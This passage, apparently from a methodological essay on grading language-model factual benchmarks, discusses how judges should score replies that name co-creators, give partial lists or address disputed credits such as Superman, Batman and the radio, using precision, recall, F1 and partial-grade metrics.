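Boring's case shows why the open instruction has to refer to roles rather than professions. A simpler wording, such as "do not accept illustrators", would exclude Boring but also Shuster, an artist who created the character by drawing him. Excluding editors or publishers could likewise reject a correct answer if a magazine's publisher also founded it.

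The list of guesses fails on either interpretation. If the five names are only possibilities, A is empty. If they are a claim that all five men created Superman, A contains four false names. The reply "Jerry Siegel or Joe Shuster" doesn't commit to either man, so A is again empty and the reply fails. A developer who finds that too harsh could add an exception for replies in which every alternative is an accepted answer.

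With a closed instruction, errors come from the list of accepted names. Somebody has to research each credit, but anyone can then inspect and correct the list, and the judge needs no knowledge of comics. An open instruction relies on the judge's memory, which is weakest on obscure works, and the judge may also mistake a famous colleague for a co-inventor. Replacing the judge with a newer model can then change which names are accepted without anyone editing the benchmark, so scores from before and after are no longer quite comparable. For a fixed set of questions, the closed form seems clearly better wherever the developers can do the research. The open form is more useful as a stopgap for a large benchmark whose reference answers nobody has time to recheck.

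### Should co-contributors count at all?

The simplest argument for accepting "Joe Shuster" as an answer to "Who created Superman?" is that Shuster did create Superman, with Siegel. A factual benchmark that marks a true answer wrong is measuring something other than factual knowledge. The choice of Siegel for the reference answer was also arbitrary. The question writer may have copied the name listed first in a credit line, and the question doesn't indicate which name the writer chose.

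One objection is that giving only one name misleads by omission. Groenendijk and Stokhof point out that "John invited Mary", as a reply to "Whom did John invite?", normally conveys that he invited only Mary. By the same logic, "Joe Shuster" falsely suggests that Shuster worked alone. Moyer and Degen's results strengthen the objection, since people who expect a single answer have no reason to ask whether there was a second creator.

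This is a good argument for the all-of rule, but it doesn't justify rejecting Shuster while accepting Siegel, because "Jerry Siegel" is equally misleading. Developers who care about the omission should list and require both names, preferably with a question that makes the requirement plain ("Which two people created Superman?"). If they accept one name, they have already decided to tolerate the omission.

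It can also be unclear who counts as a contributor. A company may have founders, early investors and a first employee who later calls himself a founder, and a judge that accepts one unlisted name may also accept people who only helped. The problem extends to formal founders. Ronald Wayne signed Apple's founding agreement and left within days, so a rule requiring every founder should require his name, yet many people would call "Jobs and Wozniak" a complete answer. This ambiguity is a reason to prefer a closed list, because someone decides once, in advance, who counts. It is a weaker reason to reject co-contributors altogether, since most benchmark questions about joint work concern people whose roles are well documented.

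The last objection is that accepting any contributor makes guessing more likely to succeed. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer to ten comic-book creators, two of whom did the work. A random guess succeeds 10 percent of the time if the judge accepts only the name in the reference answer, and 20 percent if it accepts either contributor. If the judge accepts any reply that contains a correct name, a list of three random names succeeds 53 percent of the time.

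The any-of rule removes the gain from listing several names. When only two names are true, a list of three always includes a false one, and a random pair is entirely right only about 2 percent of the time (1 in 45). A model that is guessing therefore still does best by naming one person. However, the chance that a single guess is right rises from 10 to 20 percent, so questions with several accepted names are somewhat easier to get right by luck. The effect on a whole benchmark's score would have to be measured.

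Accepting any one contributor's name seems better when the question doesn't specify how many names to give, as long as the judge still rejects false names. One name is not enough when the question asks for all the contributors.

### Deciding who counts

Both instructions need a standard for membership of G, whether a researcher applies it when compiling a list or a language model applies it as the judge. Patent law has a detailed one. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) explain in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* that, under US law, each joint inventor must contribute significantly to the conception of the invention as it appears in at least one of the patent's claims (the numbered statements that define what the patent covers). Joint inventors do not have to work in the same place, at the same time or in equal amounts.

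In *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), a US appeals court set three conditions for being a joint inventor. The person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the art to the real inventors. US case law also lets inventors "use the services, ideas, and aid of others", so help alone doesn't make somebody an inventor.

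This standard, applied loosely to Superman, includes Shuster, who gave the character his appearance. It excludes Donenfeld, who paid for the story and printed it, and Boring, who drew a character that already existed. It doesn't require equal contributions, which suits an any-of rule because a judge need not work out whether Siegel or Shuster did more.

The standard is less objective than it looks, though. Shchetynin and colleagues report that Japan's patent office looks for contributions in the description and drawings as well as the claims, so somebody could be an inventor in Japan but not in the United States. The European Patent Office checks that an application names a human inventor but doesn't verify that it names the right one. Comic-book characters have no patent claims, so the standard can't be applied directly to the question of who created Batman.

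#### Batman

The artist Bob Kane sold Batman to the company that became DC Comics, and for decades the official credit named him alone. But the writer Bill Finger wrote the first Batman story, published in 1939, and shaped the costume. Kane's early design had stiff wings and a small mask, and Finger suggested a cape and a cowl with pointed ears. Kane acknowledged in his 1989 autobiography that Finger had not received the recognition he deserved. In 2015 DC changed the credit to "Bob Kane with Bill Finger".

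Suppose the reference answer is "Bob Kane" and the reply is "Bill Finger". A judge that relied on the official credit would have rejected the reply in 2014 but could accept it in 2016, although the facts of Batman's creation in 1939 had not changed. The old credit reflected Kane's agreement with the publisher, so it was poor evidence of who did the work. Finger easily meets the three *Pannu* conditions: he helped to conceive the character, his part was large, and he did far more than explain to Kane how comics worked. G is therefore {Kane, Finger}, and either name should pass under an any-of rule.

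The objection that naming one contributor leaves out the other is stronger for Batman than for Superman. Answering only "Bob Kane" repeats a credit that left out Bill Finger for 76 years, and a developer might reasonably want to know whether models still repeat it. A question that accepts either name can't show this, because "Bob Kane" gets full marks. The developer could instead ask "Which two people created Batman?" and require both names.

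Gardner Fox is a harder case than Finger. Fox wrote the 1939 story that introduced Batman's utility belt, a few months after the character's debut. He was too late to be credited if "Batman" means the character in the first story, but the belt is part of the character readers know today, as are many later additions by other people. A patent's claims would define which version was at issue. A comic-book character has no such definition, so the developers have to choose a version, and crediting only contributors to the first published one at least keeps the list short.

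#### Fake barns

The AA-Omniscience prompt's example about the "fake barns" thought experiment looks like a similar pairing, but the correct verdict is different. In the story, Henry drives through a district full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By luck, he looks at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. Philosophers disagree about whether he *knows* this. Alvin Goldman published the case in 1976, in "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge", and credited the example to Carl Ginet.

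The question is who "originally proposed" the thought experiment, and the reference answer is Ginet. By his own account, Goldman did not come up with it, but many philosophers associate it with him because he made it famous and built a theory of knowledge around it. Publishing someone else's idea, with credit, does not count as helping to conceive it, so G is just {Ginet}. The reply "Alvin Goldman" is therefore incorrect. "Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet" is also incorrect if it means that the two proposed it together, even though it contains the whole reference answer.

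An open instruction could easily produce the wrong verdict. A judge that has often seen Goldman's name next to the fake barns may be confident that he shared the role, and under the instruction it would act on that confidence. The mistake would matter most on a benchmark like AA-Omniscience, because Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. A question with a famous wrong answer is more likely to survive that selection, and accepting the famous answer makes the question easy.

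Small changes in the question change the set of right answers. Goldman but not Ginet would be correct if it asked who *first published* the fake-barns case, while either name would be defensible if it asked who was *responsible for* the case. Jackson and colleagues' question-writing system made this kind of repair to another question, changing "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The word "originally" also narrows the barn question, and a judge with an instruction about co-contributors has to consider that word before deciding whether anyone shared the role.

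## How should a partial attribution be scored?

When a question requires every contributor's name, the judge needs a rule for replies that give only some of them. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Which two people created Superman?", the reference answer is "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster", and a model replies "Joe Shuster". The developers can count the reply as wrong, give it a separate partial grade, or award it a fraction of a point.

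Counting a partial attribution as wrong is simplest, and it is fair when the question specifies how many names to give. But a half-correct answer then scores the same as an entirely wrong one, such as "Stan Lee". People also give incomplete answers. In their 1,000-question check of SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found seven human replies that failed because they were incomplete, such as one that gave only the year when the question asked for the month and year.

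Sometimes a reply is incomplete only because the model misjudged how many answers to give. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test in which 927 questions have more than one correct option. The general instructions ask for "the correct answers", but the wording of individual questions can suggest that one is enough. Eight models each chose a single option on 10.1 to 33.0 percent of these questions. These replies all scored zero, even when the chosen option was correct.

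### Fractional credit

As before, let G be the set of people who held the role and A the set of names the reply gives for it. Then |A ∩ G| is the number of names in both.

- Precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|, the share of the reply's names that are right.
- Recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the right names that the reply gives.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average of the two that is low if either one is low.

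The reply "Joe Shuster" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A reply that names Siegel, Shuster and Bob Kane has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.80.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grade under SimpleQA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and Shuster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Siegel, Shuster and Kane | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Incorrect |
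| Shuster | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Incorrect |
| Shuster and Kane | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Incorrect |
| Kane | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Incorrect |

F1 always penalizes one missing name more than one false name. If a role has n holders, a reply that omits one of them scores 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), while a reply that names them all and adds a false one scores 2n/(2n + 1), which is higher. The difference is 0.13 with two holders and negligible with ten (0.947 against 0.952).

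I would expect most readers to be better served by an answer that omits a correct name than by one that adds a wrong name, but this depends on how they use the answer. Someone who asks which two people created Superman and reads "Joe Shuster" can see that a name is missing and look it up. Someone who reads "Siegel, Shuster and Kane" can see that there is one name too many, but not which one, and if the question was only "Who created Superman?" they can't tell that there is an extra name. A lawyer who has to contact every creator before licensing a character would rather have the extra name, because it leads to one wasted phone call, whereas a creator who is left out may sue.

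Developers who consider false names worse than missing ones can use a weighted version, F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). Setting β to 0.5 gives precision more weight. "Joe Shuster" then scores 0.83, and the reply that includes Kane scores 0.71.

F1 also rewards some guessing. Consider again the model guessing among ten comic-book creators, two of whom are correct. Naming one at random scores 0.13 on average. Listing all ten scores 0.33, because recall is perfect and precision is 0.2. An all-or-nothing rule gives both replies zero. A benchmark that uses F1 therefore needs a second metric that shows when a model is padding its answers.

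### How benchmarks with lists of answers do it

Researchers mostly developed these measures for questions with long answers. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) contains questions with at least five answers each, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted. A program compared the names in each reply with the reference list, allowing for aliases, and averaged precision, recall and F1 over the questions. The best system had an F1 of 32.8 out of 100.

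The researchers' reference lists had gaps, which is the Shuster problem on a larger scale. One of them took 200 of the questions, spent 12 minutes on each looking for answers missing from the list, and found some for 70 percent of the questions. Measured precision rose with the longer lists, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. Gaps in a reference list can make every system look less accurate than it is without changing which one looks best.

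*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scores 900 research tasks that require searching the web. Its judge records whether each item on the reference list appears in the reply, and separately lists any items in the reply that the reference doesn't contain. The example in the judge's prompt is a reply that correctly names Belgium and France but adds Italy, which has the same form as the answer "Siegel, Shuster and Kane". Because the judge records items instead of choosing a score, the developers can calculate precision, recall, F1 or an all-or-nothing score from the same output, and can switch measures later without running the judge again.

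Alongside F1, Gupta and colleagues sort replies into fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and "correct with extraneous answers". The share of replies in the last category should be reported with F1, because it shows how often a model finds every answer and then adds more names. When a question has only one answer, an extra name makes the reply a failure. For example, "Brazil and Italy" scores zero as the winner of the 1994 World Cup, although the F1 formula would give it 0.67. That rule is sensible for this question, but not when the extra name is a co-creator missing from the reference answer.

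The choice of measure affected the ranking. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 59.4 percent of tasks fully correctly, against 56.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it had the lower F1 (73.2 against 76.9). GPT-5 more often found nothing (19.9 percent of tasks against 12.8), while Gemini gave more partly correct replies. The difference in fully correct answers is within the margin of error, so it is safer to call the two models level on that measure.

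All-or-nothing scoring gets harsher as lists get longer. A system that gets each item right 99 percent of the time, independently, gets two items right 98 percent of the time and 500 items right less than 1 percent of the time. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks of roughly that size. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025 with its date, city and venue, which takes a table of 533 rows. The best system had a success rate of 5.1 percent for complete, error-free tables, and people working alone managed only 20 percent. Yet that system's F1 over individual cells was 57.3. Fractional credit is close to indispensable for such tables, but more of a convenience for a pair of names.

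The same system scored only 37.8 when graded by whole rows, so developers also have to decide what earns a point. The reply "Joe Shuster, who wrote the stories" has the right name but the wrong job. Scoring by cell would give credit for the name, while scoring by row would give none. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) adds a separate F1 for the entities that a table lists, which would score the names separately from the jobs. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) gives a claim no credit if it is false or if all of its supporting subclaims are false. Under that rule, the reply would get no credit even for the name if its only supporting detail were that Shuster wrote the stories.

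Two benchmarks from 2026 use a judge for part of the matching. In *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a program first matches what it can by fixed rules and passes only the rest to the judge. Eleven openly available models had F1 scores between 5.3 and 36.9 on lists of 5 to 161 items. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) has 9,045 questions with answer lists of three to ten items. A program pairs each item in the reply with at most one reference item, choosing the pairing with the greatest overlap in wording, and the judge then grades each pair. Unpaired reply items count as incorrect. No model reached an F1 of 37 percent without extended reasoning.

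Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran grade pairs because a judge that sees a whole list at once tends to accept it when most of the items look plausible. They found that verdicts on whole lists matched human verdicts poorly. A judge can also be too strict with whole lists. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a test about real estate, the judge rejected some correct lists because the items were in reverse order, though its overall scores stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of exact matching. Grading item by item should avoid both errors. It also seems easier, since Wong and colleagues found about 98 percent agreement between their scoring pipeline and people on individual items.

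It doesn't solve the problem of a short reference list, however. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to facts that an assistant should recall from a group chat. Precision is H/(H + E), where H is the number of reference facts in the reply and E is the number of additional facts that the judge counts. The formula doesn't separate true additions from false ones. If "Jerry Siegel" were the only reference fact, adding Shuster would halve the reply's precision, just as adding Kane would.

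Little of this evidence comes from pairs of names. QAMPARI and KnowledgeBerg require at least five answers per question, and ListQA requires at least three because its developers consider shorter lists too close to single-answer questions. Most questions about co-founders and co-creators therefore have too few answers for the list benchmarks, and they don't belong in single-answer benchmarks like SimpleQA either.

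### A separate partial grade

For AA-Omniscience, which has such a grade, Jackson and colleagues count the correct answers (c), partial answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a), and calculate three figures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right.

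Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and abstains on 200. The judge grades 400 of its replies as correct, 20 as partial and 380 as incorrect, and 20 of the incorrect replies name only one of two joint contributors. The table shows how the results change if the developers move those 20 replies to another grade.

| Grade for the 20 replies | c | p | i | a | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate |
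|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 400 | 20 | 380 | 200 | 40% | 2 | 63.3% |
| Partial | 400 | 40 | 360 | 200 | 40% | 4 | 60.0% |
| Correct | 420 | 20 | 360 | 200 | 42% | 6 | 62.1% |

Accuracy and the index rise or stay the same as the grading becomes more generous, but the hallucination rate is lowest when the 20 replies are graded partial. Grading them either partial or correct leaves 360 incorrect answers. The rate divides that number by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial replies but not correct ones. Changing the grade from partial to correct therefore raises the rate from 360/600 to 360/580, which makes the model look more prone to hallucinate.

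Each formula treats a partial answer differently. It counts the same as a wrong answer in accuracy and the same as an abstention in the hallucination rate. In the index it scores 0, halfway between a correct answer (+1) and an incorrect one (−1). Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which abstained from every question would have an index of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. By the same arithmetic, a model that named one of two creators every time and always received a partial grade would also have an index of 0.

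The grade also covers both replies that are too detailed and replies that are not detailed enough, such as "25" for 24.8. If it included "Joe Shuster" too, the total would not show how many partial answers were missing names. The "partially correct" category in DeepSearchQA has a similar weakness, because it includes both "Joe Shuster" and "Joe Shuster and Bob Kane". Developers who add a partial grade for shared credit should define it narrowly, such as at least one right name and no false ones, and publish how many answers receive it.

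### Admitting that a name is missing

A model could also reply, "One of them was Joe Shuster, but I don't know the other." Under SimpleQA's prompt, such a reply counts as "not attempted", but a single name given on its own counts as incorrect. Haas and colleagues kept both examples.

The admission is a good reason to treat these replies differently, because it shows that the answer is incomplete and so avoids implying that Shuster worked alone. This matters most for "Who created Superman?", since when the question asks about "two people", the reader can already see that a name is missing.

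In SimpleQA the difference affects the overall score, which Wei and colleagues calculate as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n), where c is the number of correct answers, i the number incorrect and n the number of questions not attempted. A model with 400 correct answers, 400 incorrect and 200 not attempted scores 44.4 percent. If it had admitted the gap in 20 of the incorrect replies, it would score 44.9 percent. They also describe an alternative score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer and nothing for an unattempted one. With a penalty of nine points, the 20 admissions would raise the model's score by 180 points, nearly half of what its 400 correct answers add.

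The AA-Omniscience formulas give an index of 4 and a hallucination rate of 60.0 percent whether those 20 replies count as partial answers, as in the table above, or as abstentions.

But "not attempted" is also the grade for "I don't know", which tells the reader nothing about who created Superman. F1 gives credit for Shuster's name, but it scores the candid reply and the bare name alike, at 0.67. A benchmark could separate all three replies by grading the candid one as partial, the bare name as incorrect, and "I don't know" as an abstention. That seems the best use of a partial grade when the question doesn't specify how many names to give, provided the benchmark scores a partial answer higher than an abstention.

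### True but less specific answers

"Two men from Cleveland" is also a true answer to the Superman question, but it names nobody. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, score such answers by arranging the reference answers in levels, from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the levels are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is exp(−λ(k − 1)), where k is the number of the most specific level it matches and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ at about 0.69, the three answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

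They applied this to 12,452 questions, using a language model to write the less specific answers from short descriptions in the database Wikidata. When models answered in the usual way, accepting every level of specificity raised accuracy by only about 5 points, since the models tended to give specific answers even when those were wrong. They then sampled several answers to each question and had a model reply with whatever the answers had in common. Three different dates in 1958, for instance, became "1958". With that method, accepting every level raised accuracy by nearly 20 points, so the models could often give a correct but less specific answer where their usual answer was wrong.

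SimpleQA has no scale for partial credit. It grades "more than 50k" as "not attempted" when the reference answer is 120,000 citations, because the response neither confirms nor contradicts that figure.

A developer could also put shared credits on levels, with "Siegel and Shuster" at the top, either name alone below it, and "two men from Cleveland" at the bottom. Levels fit shared credits less well than birthplaces, because "Joe Shuster" may suggest that nobody else was involved, whereas "England" doesn't suggest that Lewis was born outside Essex. Yona and colleagues point out that less specific answers are also easier to guess, since a model can say "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. When they checked a sample of their reference answers, they counted an answer as faulty if it followed from the form of the question alone, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. "A writer and an artist"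 would be a similar answer for the creators of a comic-book character, and it should earn nothing.

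## What should a judge do when the attribution is disputed?

Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster created Superman together, so a judge that accepts "Joe Shuster" is accepting a true answer that the reference left out. The credit for inventing radio is disputed. Alexander Popov worked in Russia and Guglielmo Marconi worked separately in Italy and Britain, and each has supporters who consider him the inventor. A judge that accepts or rejects "Alexander Popov" is therefore taking a position on a historical dispute.

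### Shared credit and rival credit

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model should reply when a web search returns different answers. Its test for separating the two cases is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. If so, the answers are complementary and a good reply combines them. If the answers are incompatible because experts or historians disagree, a good reply describes the disagreement neutrally. The judge's rubric in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) similarly does not treat sources as conflicting when they add different but compatible details.

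Siegel and Shuster pass this test. Popov and Marconi fail it if the question is who came first. The wording of the question can change which answers are valid. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, so "Who invented calculus?" has two true answers and an any-of rule suits it. "Who published calculus first?" has one true answer, Leibniz. The answer "Newton and Leibniz invented calculus together" is false, although both names are right.

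Models have trouble distinguishing complementary answers from conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues gave five models search results for 458 questions and definitions of five categories, including these two. The best model chose the right category 65.3 percent of the time. A judge that sees only a question, a reference answer and a reply has less information, so the developers should mark in advance which questions are disputed.

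### How models answer disputed questions

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in June 2026 on 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Each dispute had to have claimants from at least two countries and a peer-reviewed source documenting the competing claims. They asked about each one in twelve languages, both as an open question ("Who invented the radio?") and as a choice between two names. They put each of the resulting 1,380 questions to every model five times.

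A language model then coded the 75,896 usable responses on a three-level scale. By its coding, 4.6 percent presented one claimant as settled fact, 34.9 percent gave a main claimant but mentioned a rival or noted that credit sometimes goes elsewhere, and 60.5 percent presented the credit as openly contested.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the models acknowledge disputes. Only 21 of the 115 questions in each language were open, and the rest named two claimants, which encourages a model to discuss both. On the open questions, the kind benchmarks ask, 11.2 percent of responses gave a single claimant as settled fact, compared with 3.1 percent on the others. The coding rules also counted "there is no single inventor" as openly contested, so that category can include replies that only describe shared credit.

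Models named only one claimant in 23.6 percent of responses about who discovered insulin, where Frederick Banting is much better known than his Romanian rival Nicolae Paulescu. They did so in only 0.8 percent of responses about radio and in none about calculus.

The language of the question also affected which claimants the models named. The table shows how often they named a claimant when asked in the language of the country most associated with his claim, and when asked in the other eleven languages.

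| Claimant | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng (movable type) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Alexander Graham Bell (telephone) | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
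| Nicolae Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Popov is the extreme case. Averaged over all claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the chance of a mention by 6.3 percentage points. It raised the odds by 80 percent (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 143 percent), and tripled them on open questions. Differences of a few points may mean little, because the control also showed them. The team used magnetic resonance imaging as the control because all its main claimants are associated with English, and those claimants still gained 2 to 4 points when the question was in English.

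To check the coding, Guey and colleagues had two models from different companies code the same responses. The models agreed on 98.4 percent of decisions about whether a response named a given claimant (kappa 0.95). On the three-level scale, they agreed on only 79.1 percent of responses (kappa 0.61). About four in five of those disagreements were over whether a response merely mentioned a rival or presented the credit as openly contested.

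Merging those two levels raised agreement to 97.0 percent but left kappa at 0.60. Single-claimant responses are rare, so two annotators would agree on about 92 percent of responses by chance. These figures imply that, of the responses at least one annotator marked as giving a single claimant, both marked fewer than half. No human coder checked the results, so errors that the two models share would not show up.

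### What a single-name reference does to the score

Suppose a benchmark asks who invented the radio, its reference answer is "Alexander Popov", and the judge accepts any reply that contains his name. Of these responses, the judge would accept 85 percent of the Russian ones and 48 percent of the others. The benchmark would report a 37-point accuracy gap between languages, although the gap only reflects how often the models mention Popov.

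If the reference answer were "Guglielmo Marconi", the gap between languages would almost vanish, because models named Marconi in 100 percent of Italian responses and 98 percent of responses in the other languages. Whether the models appear to know less in some languages therefore depends on which claimant the question writer chose.

A stricter judge, however, could penalize a model for explaining that the credit is disputed. Models presented the credit for radio as openly contested in 77.8 percent of responses. A reply that sets out the claims of Marconi, Popov and Nikola Tesla without choosing between them looks much like a list of guesses, which neither SimpleQA's prompt nor SimpleQA Verified's accepts, while "Marconi" alone would be graded correct. Across all the disputes, GPT-4o mini presented the credit as openly contested in 19.0 percent of responses and GLM-5.1 in 82.6 percent, so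 a stricter judge could rank GPT-4o mini higher because it tells the user less.

Many benchmarks avoid that problem by asking for only the answer, as Jackson and colleagues do. The model then has to pick a name and can't mention the dispute. Guey and colleagues gave no such instruction, so their results don't show which name each model would pick or how much the choice would vary by language.

Developers can drop a disputed question, accept every defensible claimant, require the reply to mention the dispute, or rewrite the question to specify a source or an event.

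### Dropping the question

Benchmarks commonly drop disputed questions, which leaves the judge with nothing difficult to decide. When Haas and colleagues did this for SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by about two points. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions with one distinct answer that a prevalent source explicitly supports. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) requires reviewers to reject questions that rest on "transient scholarly debates" without proper context.

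The policy works only if somebody notices the dispute. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions and then revise or remove ambiguous ones. It removed a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if the price were 70 cents per pound. That question plainly lacks context, but "Who invented the radio?" looks clear even though the credit is disputed. Lee and colleagues distinguish ambiguity that is visible in a question's wording from ambiguity that takes knowledge of the subject to detect, and a disputed credit is usually the second kind.

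Disagreement between models can be a sign that an attribution is disputed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of models from the number of obscure facts they know. It drops a question if a more capable model gets it wrong while a less capable one gets it right, because larger models may legitimately disagree with the reference answer. This rule would catch a question about who invented radio if the stronger model answered "Popov" and the weaker one "Marconi", but not if both gave the more famous name.

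Even when the filter works, the benchmark can no longer measure whether a model can identify a disputed credit, or which claimants the model tends to leave out. Banting appeared in almost all the insulin responses, but Paulescu appeared in only about 69 percent, and a benchmark without the insulin question would not show this difference.

The loss is also uneven across subjects. Questions about inventions and discoveries are more likely to be removed than questions about birth dates and sports results, which usually have a single official record. A high score on the remaining questions is good evidence that a model remembers uncontested facts, but poor evidence that it gives a fair account of who invented what.

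### Accepting every defensible claimant

The developers could instead list Marconi, Popov and the other serious claimants, and have the judge accept any of them. This removes the false rejections caused by an arbitrary choice of reference, and should remove most of the gap between languages. Judges also seem well suited to the task, since the two annotators in the disputed-inventions study agreed almost perfectly on which names a response contained.

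When the question is who came first and reliable sources disagree, a judge that accepts any answer supported by a reliable source will accept some false answers. Accuracy on these questions shows only that a reliable source supports the model's answers, so developers should report it separately.

They also need a threshold for including a name on the list. Guey and colleagues' requirement of a peer-reviewed source is reasonable, but it still leaves five main claimants for radio, which makes a lucky guess much more likely. A looser threshold could admit almost anyone. *ConflictScore* (2026) counts a claim as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Its test data includes passages with planted errors, such as one that credits *Dreams from My Father* to Joe Biden instead of Barack Obama. That definition suits a test of whether a model notices contradictions,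 but it would put Biden on the list of defensible authors.

When a reply names two rival claimants, the judge should accept it only if it presents their claims as separate or competing. "Marconi and Popov invented the radio together" is false, but an ordinary any-of rule would accept it because both names are on the list.

### Requiring the reply to acknowledge the dispute

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) applies a strict version of this policy. It gives a model two Wikipedia passages that contradict each other, for example on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. A reply is correct only if it gives both answers, presents them as contradictory and shows no preference. It is partially correct if it gives only one answer or favours one, and incorrect if it merges the two as though both could be true.

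In one human-graded test, the best model, Llama 3 70B, replied correctly 10.4 percent of the time, and 43.8 percent when the prompt told it to watch for contradictions. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in eight newer models. Telling them to point out conflicts raised the share they identified by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. Without that instruction, the most common error was to choose one answer and leave out the rest. Cattan and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled conflicting opinions as intended in 36.2 percent of cases under a plain prompt and 73.3 percent when it first had to classify the disagreement.

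A low score under this policy may therefore mean only that nobody told the model to mention disputes. Telling the model to do so has a small drawback, because the four models that Nachshoni and colleagues tested on questions without conflicts gave slightly worse answers when told to look for conflicts. A benchmark that asks for "just the answer" can't fairly use this policy.

The ban on preferences is also too strict for most historical disputes. A reply that considers the Wright brothers' claim to the first airplane stronger than Santos-Dumont's, and gives a reason, may be better history than a neutral one. Under the grading policy of *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a benchmark of questions about medical studies, models should weigh competing evidence and not fall back on "passive equivocation". A sensible rule for disputed credits would be to require the reply to mention the rival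 claim but allow it to favour either side.

Judges are less dependable at grading how a reply handles a dispute than at spotting names. Nachshoni and colleagues report correlations of 0.62 to 0.67 between their judge's scores and a person's. Cattan and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with people on 89 percent of 100 replies, but it had a separate prompt for each type of conflict, with examples of good and bad replies. The difficulty is in judging how contested a reply makes the credit sound, and judges using the three-level scale in the disputed-inventions study disagree about this. Developers could ask judges the easier question of whether a reply names a second claimant from a fixed list and presents that person as a rival.

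### Fixing the source or the event in the question

Rewriting the question removes the dispute before the judge sees it. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) did this with 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, then edited the question slightly for each one so that only that answer fitted. "Who sings the song What a Beautiful Name?" became two questions, one about the group (Hillsong Live) and one about the lead singer (Brooke Ligertwood). More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

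The work was difficult because many of the ambiguities became apparent only after research. The lists of answers from two workers who searched independently had an F1 of only 60.8 percent with each other. After another worker reviewed the lists, the F1 between workers and researchers was 89.0 percent on a sample of 50.

A developer can split many disputes over credit into separate questions in the same way. Bi Sheng worked about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, so "Who developed movable type in eleventh-century China?" and "Who introduced printing with movable metal type to Europe?" each have one answer. For radio, a developer could ask who applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896 (Marconi) or who demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in May 1895 (Popov). These questions are fair and easy to grade, but the added dates and places hint at the answers, and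 none of the questions tests whether the model knows that the credit is disputed.

A language model can do the rewriting cheaply. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to rewrite questions so that each had a unique, undisputed answer, and kept a question only if the model's confidence that the original answer still held was above 0.7. But a model may be just as confident about a famous name that is wrong, as could happen with Alvin Goldman and the fake barns.

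When historians disagree about the event itself, the question has to specify a source. "According to DC's official credit in 2014, who created Batman?" has one answer, Bob Kane, which anyone can check. But the question now tests knowledge of a credit line, and a model could answer it correctly without having heard of Bill Finger.

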